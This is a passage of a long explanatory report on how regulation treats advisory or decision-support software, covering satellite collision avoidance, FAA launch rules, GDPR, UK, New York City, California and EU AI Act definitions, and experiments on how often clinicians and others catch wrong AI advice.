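| 100 m | About 1 in 1,500 | Yes |
| 50 m | About 1 in 150,000 | No |

The first and last rows both fall below the threshold, for opposite reasons. With an uncertainty of 50 metres, the operator has good evidence that the objects will miss. With 1,000 metres, the operator knows so little about where they are that no single outcome looks likely, a problem known as probability dilution. Someone who sees only "below threshold" can't tell these cases apart.

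NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) generally consider a manoeuvre when the probability of a collision reaches about 1 in 10,000. Each has a specialist team that studies the warnings and advises the people who run the mission. ESA has estimated that a typical satellite in low orbit receives hundreds of alerts a week, of which about two need detailed work by an analyst. It makes a little more than one such manoeuvre per satellite per year on average. Analysts can ask for more tracking, wait for a better estimate, or check that the proposed burn doesn't send the satellite towards another object.

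SpaceX lets its Starlink satellites plan and carry out avoidance manoeuvres without a controller approving each one. In 2025 they moved when the probability of collision reached about 3 in 10 million, and the constellation made roughly 300,000 manoeuvres during the year, or more than 800 a day. ESA's method could not handle that many. If SpaceX required a controller to approve each manoeuvre, one person working around the clock would have less than two minutes for each, and the review would be in name only.

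Starlink's system has less human involvement than ESA's, but its lower threshold is more cautious because it triggers a manoeuvre at a smaller collision risk. All three cases in the table would exceed it, including the one with poor tracking. But a manoeuvre right at Starlink's threshold prevents a collision only about once in 3.3 million times, compared with about once in 10,000 at ESA's. SpaceX can make so many unnecessary moves because each one uses little propellant, but frequent moves make its satellites harder for other operators to predict.

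Two operators can also cause a collision if both move their spacecraft to avoid one. Under a 2021 agreement with SpaceX, NASA does not maneuver its spacecraft when one comes close to a Starlink satellite, and the Starlink satellite moves out of the way. The same coordination problem led aviation authorities to require pilots to follow collision-avoidance advisories.

### Missed warnings and false ones

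When software produces a false warning, an analysis team may find that the estimate rests on one bad radar track and recommend against moving the satellite. An automatic system that acts on the same warning usually just uses some propellant and perhaps interrupts service briefly. A fault that many satellites share is more worrying. For example, a reversed sign in the burn calculation could send them all the wrong way before anyone noticed.

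When a system fails to warn of a collision, the team has no warning to examine. In February 2009 the working satellite Iridium 33 hit a dead Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251, producing about 2,000 fragments large enough to track. A public screening service had predicted that the two would pass 584 metres apart. Many other approaches that week looked closer, so this one did not stand out.

In 2019, ESA and SpaceX exchanged emails about a predicted close approach between ESA's Aeolus satellite and a Starlink satellite. The estimated collision probability was then about 1 in 45,000, and SpaceX saw no need to move. Later estimates rose to about 1 in 600, but SpaceX said afterwards that a bug in its on-call paging system had kept its operator from seeing the further messages. ESA moved Aeolus, and the satellites passed safely.

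A paging system only alerts someone to look, which makes it about as advisory as software can be, yet its failure removed one of the two operators from the decision. Having a person in command therefore protects well against false warnings but very little against missed ones, which cause the lasting damage in orbit.

### Launch safety

Most large rockets carry a flight safety system that can end the flight, usually by destroying the vehicle. If a rocket strays towards a town, there are only seconds to decide whether to use it. Traditionally, a safety officer watches tracking displays and sends the destruct command. An autonomous system on board the rocket does the same job by repeatedly calculating where the rocket would land if its engines stopped and comparing that point with a boundary on the map.

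The FAA (2026) announced in March that all US launch and reentry licences fall under one set of rules, Part 450. How reliable the flight safety system must be depends on the average number of casualties expected if a given failure occurs. According to an FAA notice in the Federal Register (2025), an average between 0.001 and 0.01 in areas the operator doesn't control requires a "reduced reliability" system, and a higher average requires a "highly reliable" one. Even for a reduced reliability system, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety-critical system design, test, and documentation* requires a design in which no credible fault can increase the risk to the public beyond that of normal operation.

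For the upper tier, Part 450 keeps the older rules' requirement of 0.999 reliability at 95% confidence. An operator would need about 3,000 successes in a row to show this by testing alone, so companies combine tests with analysis of the design. The requirement applies to equipment on the rocket and on the ground, and it is the same whether a safety officer or an automated system makes the decision.

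Other launch software is treated differently under Part 450, which covers any software or data that could present a hazard to the public by working, malfunctioning or not working at all. FAA's guidance on meeting this rule, *Computing System Safety* (2020), includes among its examples software that only displays safety data and wind-weighting software, which calculates how a launch crew should aim an unguided rocket to allow for the wind.

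The rule bases criticality on severity combined with the software's degree of control, so here advice can earn a discount. One method that the FAA accepts comes from a US military standard and has five levels of control:

| Level | Software that acts | Software that informs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controls hazardous hardware, with no assured chance to intervene | None |
| 2 | Controls it, but leaves time for independent safeguards | Displays information on which an operator must act immediately |
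| 3 | Issues commands that someone else must complete, with redundant safeguards | Supplies information for critical decisions, with redundant safeguards |
| 4 | None | Informs safety decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident |
| 5 | Has no control over hazardous hardware | Supplies no safety information |

A display that requires an operator to act immediately gets the same safety ranking as software that controls the hardware. The regulatory burden falls only as other safeguards make the displayed information less decisive, which is a far better reason to lower it than the presence of a person.

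Another accepted method classifies faulty information as "informational" if the operator could independently detect and correct the error, and "critical informational" if not. A tank pressure reading of minus 40 is informational, while a plausible but wrong wind correction is probably critical informational. This resembles the independent review test in US device law, except that the FAA considers whether the particular operator could catch the particular error, rather than relying on the developer's intention.

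The FAA's revised guidance, *Computing System Safety* (2021), still ties requirements to the level of criticality. It isn't binding, and companies can propose other methods. The underlying rule may be less secure, since the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, which advises the FAA on launch licensing, is considering whether to keep it.

### Ground tools and commercial operators

At NASA, advisory software is most likely to be given lighter requirements when a project classifies its ground tools. An engineer might write a class C program to plot battery temperatures after each orbit. Months later, controllers may be using the plot to decide when to shut down a heater. The program is unchanged and still can't send commands, but a wrong plot could now damage the spacecraft. The handbook provides for reassessment as software is developed or changed. A change in how people use a tool is easier to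 miss, because there is no new version to prompt a review.

Projects can also lower the burden through the hazard analysis. NASA wants them to consider independent means of protection when they define a hazard, and these can be "administrative", which would include a rule that a second controller checks each command. It is reasonable to count this check as independent if the second controller has another source of information, but if both controllers look at the same screen, the project has counted one safeguard twice.

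Private satellite operators have much more freedom. NASA's standard applies to contractors only as far as their contracts provide, and ECSS standards bind a company mainly when a customer adopts them. In 2020, the US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites' use of radio, adopted debris rules that required applicants to certify that they would assess collision warnings and reduce the risk if necessary. The rules set no probability at which an operator must move a satellite, and no development standard for the software that sorts the warnings. A company would not have to show the regulator how often that software misses a dangerous approach, whether the software only advises or has command authority.

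## Influence on the outcome: laws limited to automated decisions

Some laws on automated decisions apply in almost every sector. Their reach often depends on one adverb, which is "solely" in EU data protection law, "substantially" in New York City's hiring law and "materially" in the EU AI Act. To keep its software outside these laws, a company has to show that a person contributes enough to the decision or that the software contributes very little.

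Recruitment is the easiest place to compare these laws because they all cover it. Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for one job. Software scores and ranks the applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications and rejects the other 950 with one click. "Decision support" fairly describes the software's role for the 50 applications the recruiter read, but not for the 950 that nobody considered.

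### "Solely": the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

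If "solely" is read literally, a company can avoid the rule just by putting an employee between the software and the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21. The case concerned a woman who could not get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts, sent a lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

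The Court rejected this advisory label. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. The score also affected the woman significantly, because the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing that score is therefore itself an automated decision, and the agency needs one of the exceptions in Article 22.

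The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to the applicant, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how the scoring works.

After this ruling, how much a person relied on the software matters more than whether a person took part. But the Court set no threshold for "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court took the word from the German court's description of the facts, and says it is unclear whether a score is a decision at all. Frequent agreement with the score was also ambiguous evidence of reliance, because a careful loan officer would usually agree with an accurate score anyway. The catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that people reject or correct, would be better evidence.

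In the recruitment example, the 950 rejections probably count as solely automated even without the SCHUFA ruling, because the recruiter's click added nothing. The ruling adds a risk for the vendor, because an outside company that produces the scores may itself be making the decisions if employers draw strongly on them.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Since February 5, 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can also make regulations that specify whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular cases.

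The same reform made automated decisions easier to justify. A company that uses ordinary personal data no longer needs a contract, a law or consent to automate a decision, but it must still tell people about the decision, let them contest it and let them obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Companies therefore have less reason to pretend that a person decides.

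The Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. It treats their decisions as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. Their decisions would not count as entirely automated even if an official approved all of them without reading them.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has looked at how employers apply the ordinary test. Its report *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence from over 30 employers that volunteered to talk to the ICO between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought they were using their tools for decision support, but according to the report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence indicated that in practice they were making solely automated decisions.

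In one of the chapter's case studies, which closely resembles the recruitment example, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green, and the manager has been trained to review every score. But the manager looks at the green candidates first, reviews some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red candidates' rejections solely automated. In a contrasting example, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score and answers, can also consult CVs, and then decides on each candidate. This counts as meaningful involvement, so whether the rules cover this kind of tool depends on how the recruiter uses it.

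Employers buy these tools largely to save the time that such a review would take. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate positions. Spending five minutes on each would take more than 800 hours. The ICO saw this tension most clearly when employers rejected people. It also noted that many developers had not designed or marketed their tools to make decisions, so the tools were not being used as intended.

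The ICO did not conduct an audit or study the effects on applicants, and its findings don't provide a reliable rate for all UK employers. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator may be more careful than average, so the problem could be worse at other employers.

The ICO does not treat every automatic rejection as a decision. Some employers begin with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. In the ICO's view, software that rejects people for their answers only enforces a fixed rule and doesn't evaluate them. That is sensible for a legal requirement, but employers also use kill questions for qualifications they have chosen to require, and a badly chosen requirement could exclude many capable people without anyone noticing. The ICO (2026) consulted on new guidance about automated decisions until May 29.

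### "Substantially": New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation, if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions on hiring or promotion. The employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias each year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, CIO Dive reported.

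The law would cover many advisory tools if "substantially assist" had its everyday meaning. The city's final rule narrowed it to three situations. An employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement. Some hypothetical weightings illustrate the effect:

| How the employer weighs the criteria | Does the law apply? |
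|---|---|
| Software score 40%, interview 30%, work sample 30% | Yes |
| Software score 30%, interview 40%, work sample 30% | No |
| Two software scores at 33% each, interview 34% | Apparently not, if each score is a separate criterion |

In the last case, software accounts for two-thirds of the result. Weights are also a poor measure of influence. If all the finalists interview about equally well, a score with a weight of 30% can decide who gets the job. Many recruiters never assign weights, so the employer can choose afterwards how to describe the process.

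The company with 1,000 applicants should be covered, because the score was the only basis for 950 rejections. It might argue that its recruiter was free to open any of those applications and gave the interview more weight than the score. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that employers fall outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision. Nobody checks whether they do before the employer starts using the tool. State legislators have proposed bills to close the loophole and let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors.

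Student investigators found posted audit reports for only about one employer in 20. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports 18 audit reports and 13 notices among the 391 employers they checked. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives smaller counts from the same research, with 14 audit reports and 12 notices among 267 employers.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, might have concluded that its managers play a larger role than the software, or might be ignoring the law. The study's title refers to the fact that outsiders can't tell which.

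The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Most met a rule of thumb that US regulators use to look for discrimination, but the researchers suspected that employers with worse results had kept them private. If an audit could support a discrimination suit, a lawyer might advise the client that breaking the law was "less risky than providing evidence for such litigation".

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective". The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology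 vendor's post. The city received only two complaints in those two years.

The low number of complaints is not very reassuring, because applicants learn about the software mainly from the notice, and an employer that considers itself exempt doesn't send one. The comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, said the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. The city has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better inspections would help, but they would not change the city's narrow definition.

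### California's two definitions

California's privacy regulator also uses "substantially", but with a different meaning. Its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those on jobs, loans, housing and health care. Substantial replacement means using the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

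An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision by supplying a key factor. The regulator dropped this provision in 2025, during a rulemaking in which businesses had objected to the draft's breadth. If a recruiter carefully reads all 1,000 applications but gives the software's score the most weight, New York City's law and California's draft would apply to the employer, but California's final privacy rules would not.

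The recruiter who rejected 950 people without reading their applications analysed nothing about them, so those decisions should be covered. From January 1, 2027, businesses that use such technology must notify people, tell them on request how it was used on them and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

California's employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, are much broader. They define an automated-decision system as a computational process that makes a decision or "facilitates" human decision-making about an employment benefit. A broad definition is easier to defend here because the rules' main duty, not to discriminate, already applied to employers, but the rules also add some work, such as keeping records for four years.

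### "Materially": the EU AI Act

The AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in its Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight, among others. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify, a system must meet at least one of four conditions.

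The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains the conditions with examples:

| Condition | Example that can be exempt | What would rule out the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring documents or labelling them "useful" and "less useful" |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different result |
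| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking completed benefit assessments for inconsistencies | Replacing or influencing an assessment without proper human review |
| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide that claim |

Under the draft, meeting a condition is enough even if some risk remains, so the provider does not also have to prove that errors would be harmless. The Commission tries to limit that risk by reading the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

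A system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Most software that judges people therefore can't be exempt, since predicting how well someone will perform at work is profiling. This rule can also apply when the people profiled aren't the candidates. The draft describes software that looks for unusual hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Checking for unusual decisions could be exempt by itself, but profiling the recruiters makes the system high-risk.

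The European Commission published the draft guidelines on May 19, 2026. It extended the consultation to July 23 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Amendments to the Act known as the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products under EU product safety law to August 2, 2028.

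### Four ways the draft limits advisory labels

Under the draft, human involvement by itself does not affect whether a system is high-risk, so providers can't exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is high-risk. The law firm Freshfields notes that the human's role may still help a provider argue that the software's task is limited or preparatory. For example, if an official assesses each claim from the beginning and the software only finds the relevant laws, the official's work is evidence that the software contributes little.

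The narrow reading matters most for the condition on preparatory tasks, which is the closest to decision support. Software can inform a person's assessment and still be exempt if it supplies only general information. Once it makes a specific recommendation or evaluates the case, the Commission considers its role decisive. US device law exempts much more, including software that ranks chemotherapy drugs for an individual patient.

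Classification depends on a product's intended purpose, as in US device law, but a provider can't define that purpose with a disclaimer alone. The European Commission considers the provider's instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents together. If the terms of service forbid use in hiring but the provider's website shows a recruiter using the product to shortlist candidates, the terms don't exempt the product from high-risk classification. A product presented as suitable for almost anything can also be high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses.

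The draft treats linked components as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision. Otherwise, a vendor could split a hiring product into separate modules for extracting skills from CVs, comparing them with the job description and sorting the results, then claim that each performs a small procedural task. The same principle applies to AI agents that work together.

### A ranking tool and an interview scheduler

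The Commission's examples of high-risk AI include a tool that compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters a list such as "top 5 candidates". Recruiters can review, override or add to the list, but the tool is still high-risk because its ranking is a primary input to their decision and could place women or people with disabilities lower.

An interview scheduler can be exempt. It compares calendars, proposes times, sends reminders and arranges any sign language interpretation a candidate requests. It is part of recruitment but doesn't affect who gets the job. If the vendor linked it to the ranking tool so that it offered interviews only to the top five candidates, the scheduler would be carrying out the selection, and the Commission would probably assess the two as one system.

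The ranking tool would remain high-risk even if a recruiter carefully read all 1,000 applications. Such a review would probably take the employer's decisions outside the UK's restrictions and California's privacy rules, and also outside Article 22 if the recruiter didn't draw strongly on the ranking. The provider has to classify the tool before selling it, when it can't know which customers will read every application and which will stop at 50, although the result seems harsh on an employer that pays for proper review.

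### The burden on clerical tools

Businesses can reply that such a broad reading will burden software that does little more than office work. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* tells employers that the exemption offers "limited relief". DLA Piper (2026) warns that the draft "may set a high bar" for providers of general-purpose AI, many of which mention recruitment or legal research in their marketing. An assistant that most customers use to tidy up emails could be classed as high-risk because its marketing mentions a few such uses.

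The objection is weak for simple tools. Besides the scheduler, the Commission would exempt software that acknowledges applications, confirms a lawyer's bar membership or warns a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to end. Providers would still have to document and register the exemption, but would avoid the main high-risk duties. General-purpose providers have a stronger objection, although they can reduce the problem by clearly excluding high-risk uses and not advertising them.

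The line is hardest to apply to tools whose clerical work involves some judgement. Software that writes a job description from qualifications chosen by a recruiter can be exempt, but the same software is high-risk if it chooses the qualifications. Search tools are even harder to classify. The Commission would exempt a tool that organises CVs into a searchable database, but a search for accountants might return 300 CVs. Listing them alphabetically is clerical, but sorting them by estimated suitability is a ranking. If a recruiter reads only the first page of results, the remaining candidates are in the same position as the 950, though vendors will complain that the rule penalises a useful search function.

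## How often people catch wrong machine advice

Rules that ease the burden on decision support usually assume that people reviewing a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. Researchers test this by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. In the studies below, people caught the error between about one in five times and three in four times.

Agreement with wrong advice doesn't prove that the advice caused the mistake, because a person working alone may well make the same error on a hard case. The most informative experiments therefore compare aided decisions with unaided ones, a comparison that several well-known experiments lack.

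### Wrong suggestions in medical imaging

In the best-known medical experiment, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers told them that an AI system had suggested a rating for each image, but the suggestions were simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

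| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would not see how much experience matters. But even the very experienced radiologists got most of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

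The main limitation, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, is that nobody read the images without the supposed AI. Some of the 12 may have been difficult to read anyway. A radiologist could also reject the suggested category and choose another wrong one, so the true catch rate may be somewhat higher than the rate in the last column.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) where there was none. On the scans with these false alarms, inexperienced readers correctly gave the "unremarkable" rating 19 times out of 30 without the AI, but only 7 times out of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The results show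 that false alarms changed beginners' judgments, but with only 30 ratings per group, they are weak evidence that experts are immune.

AI can also mislead radiologists by wrongly showing no cancer. In an experiment with such errors, the median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. The missed cancers are omission errors, like those the medical students made in the prescribing experiment.

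### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. One group got the unmodified recommendations, and the other got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

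The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group, whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the other three, it got about 62% of the flawed cases right. Many physicians therefore reached the right diagnosis despite the bad advice, but some may never have seen it. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

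The trial had no group without AI, so it compared bad advice with good advice. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped without solving the problem.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, September 2026), a randomised simulation, came closer to an ordinary consultation. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. The researchers planted no errors because the cases were hard enough for the assistant to make its own.

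The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations, and the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of those (57%), for an apparent catch rate of 43%. In the comparison consultations, the assistant ran with its suggestions hidden from the physicians. It was wrong in 47 of these, and the physicians still gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 (40%). After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance with so few cases. Most of the agreement with wrong advice probably came from errors the physicians would have made anyway.

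Overall, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in about 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. The gain came from the harder cases, but on the easiest quarter physicians did about 8 points worse with the assistant. The researchers chose difficult cases and barred outside references, so a normal clinic could see a smaller benefit. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

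### Doctors and nurses judging wounds

*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 223 physicians and nurses who judged from images whether a wound showed maceration, a softening of the skin caused by moisture. Participants first worked alone and then with recommendations from an image-recognition model, some of which were wrong. The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high with a correct recommendation as with a wrong one. For example, 89% accuracy with correct recommendations and 45% with wrong ones would give about that ratio.

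Adding the AI had no clear overall effect on accuracy, because wrong recommendations lowered it and correct ones raised it. This is weak evidence about a real product, whose balance of right and wrong answers could be very different. A more useful finding is that participants who had done well without AI also did better with it. Their trust in AI made no significant difference, so a hospital can't assume that sceptical staff will catch the errors.

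An earlier experiment with the same task, *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, 2024), measured the catch rate more directly. It gave 210 physicians and nurses six recommendations each, three of them wrong, without warning them that any might be. They agreed with about 39% of the wrong ones, counting "not sure" as half. The figure was 29% for people with certified wound care training and 46% for those without. Random guessing on these yes-or-no questions would have produced 50% agreement, so the people without the training did barely better than chance. The participants judged only from photographs, however, while a nurse at the bedside could examine the wound.

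### Whether explanations help

Criterion 4 of the FDA test assumes that professionals can judge a recommendation independently if they can see the basis for it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this assumption with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats, with its mistakes left in.

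| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points, not statistically significant | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points, not statistically significant | 63% to 80%, for the first diagnosis |
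| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct errors. Their data support this when reasoning is compared with the list, but not with the bare diagnosis, because radiologists shown the reasoning followed wrong answers about as often as those shown only a diagnosis. The reasoning group did better partly because its AI was right more often and partly because its members accepted more of the correct answers.

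The researchers tried to separate these effects. Reasoning still did best in a regression that adjusted for whether the AI was correct, but it had no significant advantage on the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Each format also gave only four to seven wrong diagnoses, and not always on the same cases. Reasoning may well be worth displaying, but this experiment is weak evidence that it helps people catch more of the AI's errors.

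The result for the list weakens the best argument for the FDA's 2022 preference for several options, that doctors would compare them. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. An earlier randomised trial, *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (2021), offers weak support for this. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, physicians who saw it were correct in 31% of cases, compared with 39% for those without a list, but the difference could be due to chance.

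Another experiment gives little reason to rely on explanations. In a 2023 *JAMA* study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, reported by McKnight's Senior Living, clinicians judged the cause of acute respiratory failure in nine written cases. Ordinary AI predictions raised their accuracy. Systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 percentage points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Liu, Han and colleagues cite the study in their 2026 review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, when they warn that explanations can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

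Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, asked 28 physicians to diagnose each of five cases three times, first alone, then after seeing a language model's ten suggestions, and finally after reading its reasoning. The less experienced physicians improved significantly. But when the model had left out the correct diagnosis, physicians often failed to improve or got worse, even after reading its reasoning. By contrast, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports the highest accuracy when AI advice came with marks on the image. All the advice in that experiment was correct, so it measured only how well explanations get people to accept correct advice.

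One objection is that these explanations mostly came from the AI itself, whereas FDA wants doctors to have a basis they can look up. The assistant in the simulated consultations came closer to this. It drew on more than 1,000 clinical guidelines and gave brief reasons for its suggestions, yet physicians still gave its wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases. But they weren't allowed to consult other references, so the experiment can't show how many errors they would have found by doing so.

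### When advice improves decisions

The strongest evidence for AI advice comes from large trials in which software helps find something in an image. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial of mammography screening with 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

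These trials measured patient outcomes or detection rates, not how often doctors rejected wrong advice. Software that is usually right can improve the overall result even if its users catch few of its errors. The Swedish system also did more than advise, because its risk scores determined whether one or two radiologists read each image.

The evidence on open-ended diagnosis is more mixed. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A later trial gave 92 physicians five complex cases that also involved decisions on tests and treatment. NEJM Clinician reported that those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those with conventional resources alone.

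A high catch rate alone doesn't show that doctors are using the software well, because a doctor who rejected every recommendation would catch every error and get no benefit from the software. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) argues that rejecting good advice does more damage than accepting bad advice. Whether that holds for a particular tool depends on how often the tool is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

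### Evidence from outside medicine

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found the same pattern in a simulated flight task. Students monitored instruments, some of them with help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to report an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. When it recommended something that the other instruments contradicted, most of them followed the recommendation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes the researchers' explanation that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. The students weren't trained pilots, but they had reliable instruments that would have revealed each error.

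*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone, but they usually did better than the person alone.

MIT Sloan (2024) reports that combinations of people and AI often fell short on decisions but showed more promise on creative tasks. People who were better than the AI to begin with tended to gain from working with it. In one experiment on classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. This is plausibly because someone who knows birds can tell when the AI has misidentified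 one, while people who are bad at spotting fake reviews are also bad at judging the AI's verdict.

Advisory labels keep a person in charge even where the software is more accurate, which is a problem because the person may reject good advice and accept bad advice. The meta-analysis covers studies up to mid-2023, so it includes little on recent language models. These are more accurate, so people will outperform them on fewer tasks.

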